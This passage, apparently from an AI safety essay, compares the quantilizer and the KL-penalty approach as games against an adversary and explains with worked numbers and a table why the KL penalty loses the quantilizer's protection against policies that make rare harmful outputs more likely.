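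The new penalty also removes Taylor's protection. In the earlier example, a policy raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 1 percent. If the adversary gives that output a cost of a million, its contribution to the expected cost rises from 1 to 10,000.

| Game | Adversary's gain | Adversary's price | Adversary's best net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | Unlimited |
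| KL penalty, before multiplying by β | 10,000 | 999,986 | 0.082 |

In the quantilizer's game, the adversary can double its profit from this policy by doubling the cost, so the agent has to avoid the policy. In the KL game, the adversary's charge grows exponentially with the cost, so imposing a large cost on a rare output would lose it far more than it gains. Its best choice is a cost of only about 9.2, and the agent loses 0.0082 points at β = 0.1.

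An engineer could make this change for good practical reasons without noticing that it affected the guarantee, because the two games look alike and both keep ordinary text close to the reference. Someone who had never heard of quantilizers could reach the same formula from control theory, as Jaques and colleagues did, so we can't tell from the formula which route a team took.
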